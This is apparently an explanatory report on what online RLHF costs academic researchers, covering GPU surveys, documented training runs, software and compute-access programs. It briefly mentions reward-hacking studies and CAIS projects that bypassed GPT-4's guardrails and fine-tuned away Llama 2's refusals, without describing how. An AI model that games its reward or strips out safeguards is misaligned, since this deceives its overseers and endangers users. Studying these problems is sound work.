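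Researchers do not have to build any of this themselves. OpenRLHF and veRL are both free, and several of the 2026 studies built their own programs on veRL. Noukhovitch and colleagues' method became part of an open library that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its Tulu 3 models. Hu and colleagues also say that OpenRLHF can run PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards with 24 GB each, or 96 GB in total. Moving the 168 GB of optimizer data to ordinary memory reduces PPO's 252 GB to 84 GB, and moving the two frozen models there too reduces it to 56 GB.

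But using such a program still takes skill. Hu and colleagues' example command for PPO with a 70-billion-parameter model sets about twenty options, including the number of GPUs for each of the four models and for the engine. A poor choice can leave GPUs idle or exhaust their memory. The programs also have bugs, and OpenRLHF's developers had to fix some in DeepSpeed-Chat before they could compare the two programs on Llama 2. Even with enough GPUs, a doctoral student who wants to change the algorithm itself may first have to understand three or four large pieces of software.

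## What hardware academic researchers have and what it can run

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. That is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model online, even with PPO, if training uses LoRA and the answers are short. The largest documented runs used hundreds of GPUs. The third premise of the cost argument, that academics lack the hardware for online RLHF, is therefore true only for larger experiments. For medium-sized experiments, a laboratory often has enough compute for one run but not for the dozens that a project needs.

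### What researchers say they can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of the hardware academic AI researchers could use for their own projects. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. Respondents commonly had access to one to eight GPUs. A typical respondent could use four for days at a time, while the better equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days.

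Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, so they depended on their institution's machines. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, so each run was limited to the GPUs in a single machine. One respondent reported queue waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits got much longer before deadlines.

The number of GPUs matters less than it seems, because the GPUs differ so much. The cheapest common model, the RTX 3090, cost 1,300 dollars at the time, while an A100 cost 19,000. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated, from measured training steps, how long four GPUs of each kind would need to train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch:

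| GPU | Memory of one | Memory of four | Training time on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 96 GB | 77 days |
| A6000 | 48 GB | 192 GB | 40 days |
| A100 | 80 GB | 320 GB | 18 days |
| H100 | 80 GB | 320 GB | 8 days |

PPO with full training of a 7-billion-parameter policy needs 252 GB of memory, which fits on four A100s but not on four A6000s. Only 10% of respondents had any H100s. The speed gaps would be somewhat different for online training, which spends much of its time reading weights from memory instead of doing arithmetic.

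Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only 50 people, whom they found through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Researchers who are short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. Access also varied widely around the average. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

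The survey is also more than two and a half years old, though *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on it to describe academic access to GPUs. That paper's spending figures suggest that any improvement since the survey has been uneven. Among American computing departments that grant doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

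Researchers were complaining about a shortage of compute before ChatGPT was released. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language processing. It received 312 replies, about a quarter of them from industry. Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they held 86% of the total. The paper found no significant difference in GPU numbers between industry and academia as a whole, because most people in both had few GPUs and a handful had very many.

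In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 57% of respondents also said that a lack of computing power had prevented them from running an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year. This figure is more informative than a GPU count because it reflects both what people had and what they wanted to do.

### What published papers report

Published papers offer a much larger sample than surveys. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract the number of GPUs from each paper. The median was four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used thousands.

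Only 16.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined reported how many GPUs they used, so the median describes a minority of the papers. The researchers therefore also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, they could compare the published number with the author's account. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% fewer. Some authors said they had used the additional GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper.

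*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for a narrower field. It records the largest GPU setup in each of 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers from 2025 that gave a number, 35.9% used one or two GPUs, 52.4% used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. In 2020, 49.5% used one or two.

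Better GPUs explain much of the growth since then. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper by the theoretical top speed of that GPU model. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the theoretical top speed of four A100s. This agrees well with the typical respondent's hardware in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey and with the median Hao and colleagues found.

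Both sets of papers include work by companies. Papers with industry authors tended to report more computing capacity, so the figures for purely academic papers are probably lower. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by capacity accounted for 84–90% of the total.

A GPU count also doesn't show how long the GPUs ran. Four A100s could have run for an hour of testing or two months of training. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that named their GPUs and found that only 92 gave any information about the amount of compute used.

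More fundamentally, published papers cannot show experiments that nobody attempted. A researcher with two GPUs will usually choose a question they can answer with two, and the resulting paper makes two look sufficient. The low GPU counts could mean that academics need little hardware, or that they have adapted to having little. Lee and colleagues' 57% figure supports the second explanation, although it dates from 2021 and depends on respondents' own judgement.

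### Computing power and citations

Chen and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a paper's computing power and its influence, which may suggest that a shortage of GPUs does not seriously harm academic work. The top fifth of papers by computing power received 27–32% of citations and 20–33% of paper awards. Of the papers in that top fifth, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

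After adjustment for year, conference, topic, team size and the number of organisations involved, a paper with ten times the capacity ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding capacity to the statistical model raised the explained share of the variation between papers by only 0.42 percentage points. With a different way of ranking citations, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

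These results are encouraging for researchers with few GPUs, but they don't settle the argument about online RLHF. The comparison is between papers on the same topic, so it would miss any effect of hardware on the choice of topic. Citations are also a poor test of whether researchers used the right method, because an offline study can attract many citations even if an online study would have taught the field more.

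### Online runs on two to four GPUs

The clearest evidence that academics can run classic RLHF is *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO and learned reward models. Each run took 12 to 18 hours on two 48 GB GPUs, either A6000s or A40s. They estimated about 32 GPU-hours per trained policy. Training a reward model took another one to six hours.

They saved memory by using LoRA and storing the policy and reward models at 8 bits per weight. They also kept answers very short, at most 156 tokens on two datasets and 256 on the third, and noted that this limit strongly affected training speed.

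Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for 98% of the increase in reward from RLHF on a question-answering dataset. They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for being closer to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Discovering this about PPO required running PPO, and two GPUs per run were enough. The team, most of whom worked at universities, had 12 GPUs in total, which is more than most academics can use.

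In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared online and offline preference training on A6000 GPUs. They said limited computing resources led them to choose a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and they capped answers at 256 tokens. Online training used 35 GB of memory on each of four GPUs for two to three hours, while offline training used 25 GB on one GPU for up to 40 minutes. The online runs therefore took at least 12 times as many GPU-hours.

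A project at a larger scale shows a similar gap. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained two models to reason in Cantonese, using offline DPO and then online training with verifiable rewards:

| Model | Offline DPO | Online training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14 GPU-hours | 441 GPU-hours | 32 |
| 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active per token | 115 GPU-hours | 1,256 GPU-hours | 11 |

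Neither comparison isolates the extra compute that online training needs. Cheng and colleagues used DPO mainly to restore the format of the model's reasoning, and used online training for the harder job of restoring lost ability. Shi and colleagues used different data and batch sizes for their online and offline runs. But the ratios still reflect the compute researchers used, and online training took at least ten times as much in every case.

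Several alignment studies from 2026 used only one or two GPUs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) investigates reward hacking, in which a policy learns to get high scores without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The training program, the inference engine and the language model that judged the answers shared one 96 GB card. With answers of up to 1,536 tokens, a run of 300 steps took 4.8 hours on average. Runs in which the policy learned a trick that shortened its answers took 2.7 hours, while the others took 5.5 to 7.

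*Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, used two A40 GPUs for all its training. It trained every weight of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and used LoRA for those with 7 to 8 billion. With a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, no experiment took longer than 60 hours.

Online training can be very quick when answers are very short. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested how safety training affects harmful behaviour learned during reinforcement learning. Answers had at most 256 tokens, and runs took 15 to 40 minutes. Training used LoRA, and the judge needed its own GPU.

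Even a small model can take days to train. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to report its confidence accurately. Each run used a 47 GB slice of one H100 and took between 20 hours and three days.

Most of these recent studies scored answers with a program or a general-purpose judge, so they are not strictly RLHF. One exception, *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026), used a trained reward model, an 8-billion-parameter safety model. It ran GRPO with LoRA on two H100s, with a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt, reasoning and answer. Two 80 GB cards can therefore hold an online run with fairly long reasoning, although two H100s are more than many academics have.

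### The cost of a whole project

A paper needs many runs. Suppose one run takes 30 GPU-hours, about what Singhal and colleagues needed. A study might compare four conditions, such as four reward models, and repeat each with three random seeds because results vary from run to run. These 12 runs take 360 GPU-hours. If tuning and failed attempts multiply the total by five, the project takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or about 19 days on four GPUs running continuously.

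Five is a guess, but it seems reasonable given what real projects have done. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried four to six values of the KL penalty in each setting, using learned reward models and policies of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. The safety study on two H100s searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 separately for each method. *What Broke & Why* advises researchers to expect their first one to three runs to fail and to add 20–30% to the budget.

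Some projects need much less tuning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* took about 242 GPU-hours in total, or about ten days on a single card, and pilot runs used only 25 of those hours. If tuning the example project took only as many GPU-hours as its final runs, the total would be 720 GPU-hours, or seven and a half days on four GPUs.

Other projects need more compute, especially when reviewers ask for new experiments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a fine-tuning study on a university cluster, reports that experiments added after review used about 4,200 GPU-hours, although a typical training run among them used about six.

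Nineteen days of GPU time is not prohibitive, since the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days and the GPUs would be busy for about 15% of that time. But many academics share their GPUs and get them for a few days at a time. Queues add to the delay, because a researcher has to see the results of one round of tuning before starting the next. With ten rounds and a two-day wait before each, the work takes 39 days instead of 19.

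Renting GPUs would avoid the queue. Khandelwal and colleagues quote an Amazon price of about 650,000 dollars to reserve eight A100s for five years, or about 1.86 dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, 1,800 GPU-hours would cost about 3,300 dollars. This 2024 price requires a five-year commitment, so a short rental could cost a different amount. The sum is small compared with a doctoral student's salary, but most of the researchers in the survey had no cloud budget.

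If an offline run uses a tenth as many GPU-hours, the same project needs 180 GPU-hours, or about two days on four GPUs. A student could then test several ideas in the time that one online study takes. For models of this size, the argument that online RLHF slows academics down is stronger than the claim that they can't run it.

### Model sizes and answer lengths within reach

The example project takes as much compute as 60 runs. The table applies the same multiplier to documented online runs, including three much larger ones. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used four H200s (about 140 GB of memory each) to train models on tasks that involve images or several steps of action. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used 32 H100s to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 256 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

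| Online run | GPU-hours per run | Whole project on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-scored answers of up to 1,536 tokens, one GPU | 5 | 3 days |
| PPO with LoRA, 7 billion parameters, up to 256 tokens | 30 | 19 days |
| 3 to 8 billion parameters, up to 2,048 tokens, longest case | 120 | 75 days |
| Image and multi-step tasks, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 240–288 | 150–180 days |
| Reasoning, 7 billion parameters | 608 | 380 days |
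| Reasoning, 32 billion parameters | 11,264 | 19 years |

The times in the lower rows are too short, because an H100 or H200 does several times as much work in an hour as an A6000. The times also don't account for whether a run would fit in the memory of four GPUs.

The hardware that academics typically have can run online training for models of up to about 8 billion parameters with LoRA, or about 4 billion with full training, if answers stay below roughly 2,000 tokens. A run takes from a few hours to two and a half days. A lab with 24 GB cards would have to use models toward the lower end of these sizes or accept slower training.

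Training models of 7 to 8 billion parameters becomes slow when they have to reason at length or act in several steps. Runs in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* took 60 to 72 hours each, and the online stage for Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model would take four and a half days on four GPUs. A group can manage a few runs like these but will struggle to repeat them with several seeds, and it may have to stop runs early. *PriFT* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, includes online runs that took about seven hours on four GPUs and ended after 100 steps because the budget did not allow training to convergence.

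With LoRA, researchers can also train somewhat larger models, though slowly. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on four H200s, with answers of at most 256 tokens. According to the book *What Broke & Why*, a 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 only with LoRA and quantized weights. The book gives a training time of about 28 hours on the same card for a 4-billion-parameter model with a verifiable reward.

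Full online training of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is out of reach on four H100s. The policy alone needs 512 GB in training and the four cards have 320 GB, so the run would not fit in memory without offloading. Even if it did fit, one run from *Correctness vs Efficiency* would take about 117 days. Offline DPO with full training would not fit without offloading either.

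## Programs that give academics computing power

One grant from a large access program can provide more than ten times the compute needed for a medium-sized online RLHF project. For researchers who get such a grant, the fourth premise of the cost argument is false for 7-billion-parameter models with short answers. It is still true for long reasoning with 32-billion-parameter models, where the same grant provides enough compute for about two runs. But several of the best programs admit only researchers in certain countries or networks, and some take months to reply.

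### What online training needs from a shared machine

Online RLHF is awkward to run on someone else's computers. If a run splits its models over several GPUs, those GPUs should be in the same server, because they exchange data constantly. With ZeRO stage 3 on eight GPUs, each GPU has to collect about 12 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights from the others in every pass. This takes a fraction of a second over the links between A100s in one server, which carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, but would take about 10 seconds over a 10-gigabit network between servers. Research clusters usually have much faster networks, but cheap rented machines may not.

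Online RLHF runs last for hours or days, but shared clusters commonly stop jobs after a day or two. A run can resume from a saved copy, but for full PPO at 7 billion parameters that copy includes 168 GB of optimizer data. With LoRA it takes about 2 GB, so interruptions matter much less.

Online RLHF software is harder to install than software for offline training. An online run needs compatible versions of a training library and an inference engine, and few shared clusters let users change the system software. Containers, which package a program with everything it depends on, solve most of this problem on clusters that support them. The researcher also needs a policy whose weights can be updated during training, which rules out services that only return a model's responses.

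### Public research clouds

The main public program in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with machines that federal agencies and companies contribute. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-generation GPUs on five publicly funded systems and just over 900 A100s on others. If the H100-generation GPUs ran all year, they would supply about 12 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 6,000 projects like the earlier example, which needed 1,800 GPU-hours. NAIRR can allocate only part of this time because another NSF program allocates time on some of the same machines.

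The number of GPUs in each server matters as much as the total. Vista, in Texas, has 608 of the newer GPUs, the most of any system on the list, but only one in each server, so any run on several GPUs has to use the network. DeltaAI, in Illinois, has four per server with 96 GB each, so PPO's 252 GB would fit in one server. Both systems use Arm processors, and researchers may have to rebuild software compiled for the more common x86 processors.

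Other NAIRR systems suit only some kinds of online training. PATh is designed for large numbers of independent jobs. Researchers could use it to repeat a single-GPU LoRA run with many random seeds, but it is poorly suited to splitting one model across several GPUs. NAIRR also offers AI chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Intel, but the free RLHF software mainly targets NVIDIA GPUs.

Applicants write a proposal of less than three pages. According to Dahan and colleagues, reviewers meet about once a month, successful applicants hear back within three months, and getting access to the machine takes another one to three weeks. In the worst case, the wait is almost four months, nearly as long as the median research project in the survey by Hao and colleagues. All users must work through an organization based in the US, finish within 12 months and make their results openly available.

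Alignment research fits the NAIRR Pilot well, since the program's priorities include AI "interpretability, security and trust". Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes an early award for learning robots' reward functions from human feedback. But if an applicant's first choice of system is full, the program moves the project to another that can meet its needs as far as possible, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This could put an online RLHF run on a machine with one GPU per server.

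Demand for the NAIRR Pilot's resources was well above supply at the start. Antypas (2024), in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, counted more than 150 requests in the first open call, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) suggests that fewer than a quarter of them succeeded. The odds then improved, and after about a year the pilot had approved about 350 of more than 600 requests. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all fields that use AI.

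NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting program. It has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a central office, which will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply the machines. The award pays for staff and support services, so it will make existing GPUs easier to use but add few new ones.

In summer 2026, the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) offered about $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, each serving a state or a group of states. But the call for proposals, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), excludes the purchase of computing, including cloud services. Universities, states, companies and charities have to raise the money for that. NSF's share, $4–12 million per hub over five years, pays for technical staff, teaching and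 coordination. NSF names NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell among the companies that intend to help. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, so the hubs are unlikely to help anyone train a model before 2027. Their stated purpose is to speed up science with AI, so a study of how RLHF changes a model may be a less obvious fit than a study of proteins.

Some researchers elsewhere can use larger single machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of Britain's AI Research Resource, has 5,448 GPUs of the H100 generation, and the Swiss system Alps has about twice as many. In both systems, each server has four GPUs, with enough combined memory for full PPO at 7 billion parameters. Academics share these systems with other users. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* mentions an Isambard allocation for Prima Mente, a company that builds biological models. The European Union's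 AI Factories, centers built around shared European supercomputers, put particular emphasis on start-ups and smaller companies.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) gives every researcher with an account some access to its systems without a proposal. It guarantees no computing time to groups without an award, and they can use GPUs only when the system has room. Still, according to its records, many of these groups use at least as much as the smallest award would provide. This arrangement works well for many short LoRA runs, but less well for a run that needs eight GPUs at once for three days, since a low-priority job of that size may wait a long time to start.

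### Computing for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, built a cluster for academic alignment researchers. It gives them free GPU time because, in its words, "many non-industry researchers are unable to pursue advanced AI safety research". In September 2025 the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs and its own support team. Those GPUs would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours if they ran all year.

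By then, however, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity that funds research. Most newcomers therefore could not use the program that best suited academic alignment research.

The cluster's users mostly worked on other questions. CAIS describes eight of their studies in a sentence or more, and none is about online RLHF. The eight include an attack that bypassed GPT-4's safety guardrails, a lie detector, and a demonstration that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could remove most of Llama 2's refusals. These are early projects from a much longer list, so they show only that cheap computing doesn't automatically lead researchers to online training.

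In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which launched in 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and cloud credits from Amazon. NVIDIA may become a much larger source of computing. In October 2026 it pledged $250 million worth over five years to British research on AI safety. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the pledge consists of capacity at British cloud companies, and that NVIDIA had not yet chosen the companies or settled the terms.

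Most academics will not be able to apply directly for the computing power Nvidia has pledged to UK AI safety research, at least at first. The main beneficiaries are the Oxford-led BOLD laboratory, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The pledge focuses on AI agents, the security of large models and the safety of robots. Online RLHF could come under the first two, but Imperial has not said which departments or projects will benefit, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) in the college's student newspaper.

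Smaller programs often set conditions that have little to do with the research. Through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000 along with computing and office space. It strongly prefers people who will work in person at its sites in San Francisco or Berlin, and it looks for projects that use AI as their main tool. Review takes about three months after the deadline.

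Companies also give credits to academics outside safety research. Amazon's Build on Trainium program has $110 million for university research on Trainium, the company's own AI chip. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA researcher awarded $250,000 grant to increase AI accessibility* (2026) describes an award to Saadia Gabriel, an assistant professor who works on models for African languages. A group planning to use these credits for RLHF would first have to check that its training program and inference engine run on Trainium, and might need weeks to adapt them.

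### Renting the training loop

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, removes most of these hardware and software problems. The researcher writes the training loop as an ordinary program and can run it on a laptop without a GPU. Tinker does the heavy work on the company's machines. For GRPO, the two sides divide each step as follows:

1. The researcher's program sends a batch of prompts, and Tinker generates several answers to each and returns them with the probabilities of their tokens.
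2. The researcher's program scores the answers, using a reward model, a judge or a checking program, and calculates the advantages.
3. It sends the answers and advantages back, and Tinker calculates the gradients.
4. It tells Tinker to update the policy, which then generates the next batch.

With Tinker, the researcher controls the prompts, the reward and the order of the steps, which is most of what alignment researchers would want to vary. Tinker handles splitting the model across GPUs, recovering from hardware failures and copying new weights into the part of the system that generates text. Offline DPO can run on the same service, so offline methods lose most of their engineering advantage.

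Renting also avoids much of the waste in generation. When a small laboratory waits for the last few answers in a batch, its GPUs still read all of the policy's weights to generate just those answers. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, so customers who use the same base model can share one copy of its weights and the GPUs that hold it. Other customers' answers can then fill the space in the batch. Tinker charges by the token, so researchers don't pay for idle GPUs.

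Tinker's reliance on LoRA is also its main limit. It rules out studies of how full training changes a model, and there is little evidence that LoRA works as well on human preferences. Researchers can choose only from the models that Tinker offers. The service returns token probabilities but not the model's internal activations, which makes it hard to add the value model that PPO needs, so it suits GRPO and DPO on newly generated answers better than classic PPO. Researchers who use a learned reward model must also host it, either on Tinker or on their own GPU. Training a 7-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA takes about 15 GB of memory, so one 24 GB card is enough if the texts are short.

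Since August 2026, some researchers have been able to use Tinker for free. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Several of the suggested topics, such as when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more broadly, need only supervised fine-tuning. The company also suggests studying when reward hacking emerges and how it changes as the model is optimized more strongly for the reward. This work needs online training because it examines how a policy behaves while it learns from its own answers.

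Free access to chatbots is much less useful for online RLHF. OpenAI's program for academics supplies no GPUs for training, and a researcher cannot update the weights of a model that runs only on the company's servers. Dahan and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic as model services within NAIRR, separately from the cloud providers. Credits for these services can pay for a model that scores answers in place of the reward model. A run with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each needs 80,000 scores, far more than anyone could collect through an ordinary chatbot account.

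### What a grant buys in GPU-hours

NVIDIA's contribution to NAIRR is the easiest grant to convert because it comes as machines for a fixed time. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of the company's account, puts it at a minimum of four DGX servers for one month. A DGX server has eight GPUs, so the total is:

$$4 \times 8 \times 24 \times 30 = 23{,}040 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

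That would cover the example project of 1,800 GPU-hours almost 13 times. The project would occupy all 32 GPUs for 56 hours. The grant would not cover the same kind of project with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which would take about 36,500 GPU-hours (the equivalent of 60 runs at 608 GPU-hours each). With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the grant would cover two runs and leave almost no GPU-hours for tuning.

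Grants in dollars need a price. The Amazon rate that Khandelwal and colleagues quote works out at $1.86 per A100-hour, but only with a five-year commitment. The table also shows three times that rate, as a rough allowance for short rentals and newer GPUs:

| Grant | Value | GPU-hours at $1.86 | GPU-hours at $5.58 | Projects of 1,800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, typical range | $30,000–100,000 | 16,000–54,000 | 5,400–18,000 | 3–30 |
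| Tinker safety grant, maximum | $50,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 5–15 |
| Amazon's award to Gabriel | $250,000 | 134,000 | 45,000 | 25–75 |
| NVIDIA's British pledge, one year | $50 million | 27 million | 9 million | 5,000–15,000 |

The figures for Tinker and Amazon are GPU-hour equivalents, since Tinker charges by the token and Amazon's credits are for a different chip. Even so, $50,000 would cover the example project at any price below about $28 per GPU-hour. At the higher rate in the table, NVIDIA's pledge would pay for about 1,000 GPUs running all year.

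A project of this size is also small by the standards of the public programs. A sample request that Dahan and colleagues give to teachers is for 3,000 hours on at least half an A100, or at least 1,500 A100-hours, for a two-week final assignment in a class of 150 students. Voltage Park gave the NAIRR pilot one million H100-hours, according to the company's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is enough for about 550 of the example projects.

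Size is therefore a smaller obstacle than eligibility and delay:

| Program | Who can use it | Waiting time | Fit with online RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research award | researchers at US-based organizations | up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks | good on servers with four or eight GPUs |
| NAIRR start-up award | the same | about 2 weeks for review | good for pilot runs |
| NSF regional hubs | researchers in the hub's region | first proposals due November 2026 | depends on the machines each region buys |
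| CAIS cluster | existing users, holders of Schmidt Sciences grants for AI safety | not stated | good |
| NVIDIA's British pledge | mainly three university-led groups | terms not settled in October 2026 | probably good |
| Tinker | paying customers, grant holders | short for paying customers | good for GRPO with LoRA, poor for PPO |

### Deadlines, donors and track records

Most of these programs suit researchers who already know what they want to run. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to submit when they are ready to start immediately and to justify the number of GPU-hours in detail. Microsoft, which lends NAIRR projects A100 servers with fast links, prefers projects that can keep the GPUs fully busy from the start. Online RLHF projects have trouble meeting these expectations because their GPUs often sit idle while the policy finishes its longest answers. The GPU-hours they need are also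 hard to predict, because answers can grow so much during training that an estimate from the first few steps is far too low.

NAIRR's start-up awards partly solve this. They last up to three months, give access to one system, and are partly meant to let researchers measure what a larger project would need. A group can also do its tuning on its own four GPUs and save the grant for the final runs. The time limits are still a problem after a paper is finished, because reviewers may ask for new experiments long after a one-month allocation has ended.

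Academic groups need expertise as well as computing time. Antypas collected comments from researchers, some of whom wanted "just computation" because they and their students could solve problems themselves. Others were only beginning to use AI and needed "a lot of guidance". Many groups will need guidance with online RLHF because it involves several interacting programs. CAIS and Voltage Park offered direct support with their GPUs, and the need for guidance also makes NSF's decision to spend the hub money on staff look sensible. A support engineer who has already made a training library and an inference engine work together on the local machine could save every new user several weeks.

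Relying on companies is more objectionable in safety research than in most fields, because the donors have an interest in the results. Donors can also withdraw. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "on pause" in NAIRR, which left IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park. But public money has not been much more reliable. Gabriel told the Daily Bruin that all of her funding now comes from industry, and that restrictions on federal money are making this more common in computer science. In July 2025 the federal government froze $584 million of her university's research grants, most of which a judge restored over the next two months. Researchers who train open-weight models can move to another provider if a donor leaves. NAIRR applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.

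Established groups have an advantage in nearly every program. NAIRR's reviewers judge the team's experience, and Dahan and colleagues list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common reasons for trouble. A group that has never had 32 GPUs will struggle to show that it can use them. NAIRR tries to counter this by accepting organizations of any size and offering start-up awards to people with few resources. The safety programs have been narrower. CAIS has required new outside users to hold a grant from a particular charity, and NVIDIA's pledge begins with three of Britain's richest research universities. A doctoral student at a small university outside the United States may have no realistic option except Tinker or a rented server, and few academics have a budget for either.

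## What is lost when an offline method replaces an online one

Researchers may want online training because it produces a better model, or because they study how a model changes during it. In a 2025 comparison, offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO. Most of that loss is avoidable, since policies did about as well as with online DPO when the researchers refreshed the training answers only every 5 to 100 updates. But researchers cannot use a fixed set of answers to observe how a policy learns to exploit its reward. The sixth premise of the cost argument, that alignment research loses something by working offline, is therefore much stronger for research on reward exploitation than for research that just needs a well-trained model.

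### Five explanations for the online lead

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online training did better than offline training. There was good reason to doubt that it would, because the reward model in RLHF learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses directly, so the policy's new answers add no information about what people want. The researchers tested five possible explanations for the difference.

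Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as a stand-in for human labellers and relabelled four public datasets with it. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For online training, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge the policy's new answers. The policies had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally gave better answers according to the stand-in labeller, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for harmlessness and for chats from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Tuning does not explain the lead, since they tried many settings offline and only one online.

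| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save all the answers from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| A preference model judges pairs more accurately than a policy does | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its answers | The preference model was more accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
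| Losses that contrast two answers are at fault | Imitate the better answer in each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed only slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. If Tang and colleagues had kept the saved answers in their original order, offline training would have repeated the online run exactly, because both start from the same model and make the same updates. Shuffling the answers removed most of the online run's advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the policy only has to train on each answer at roughly the stage when it would have generated it.

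Good answers from a much later policy made poor training data, and offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A researcher who has to work offline should therefore sample answers from their own starting model before training, instead of downloading pairs that other models wrote.

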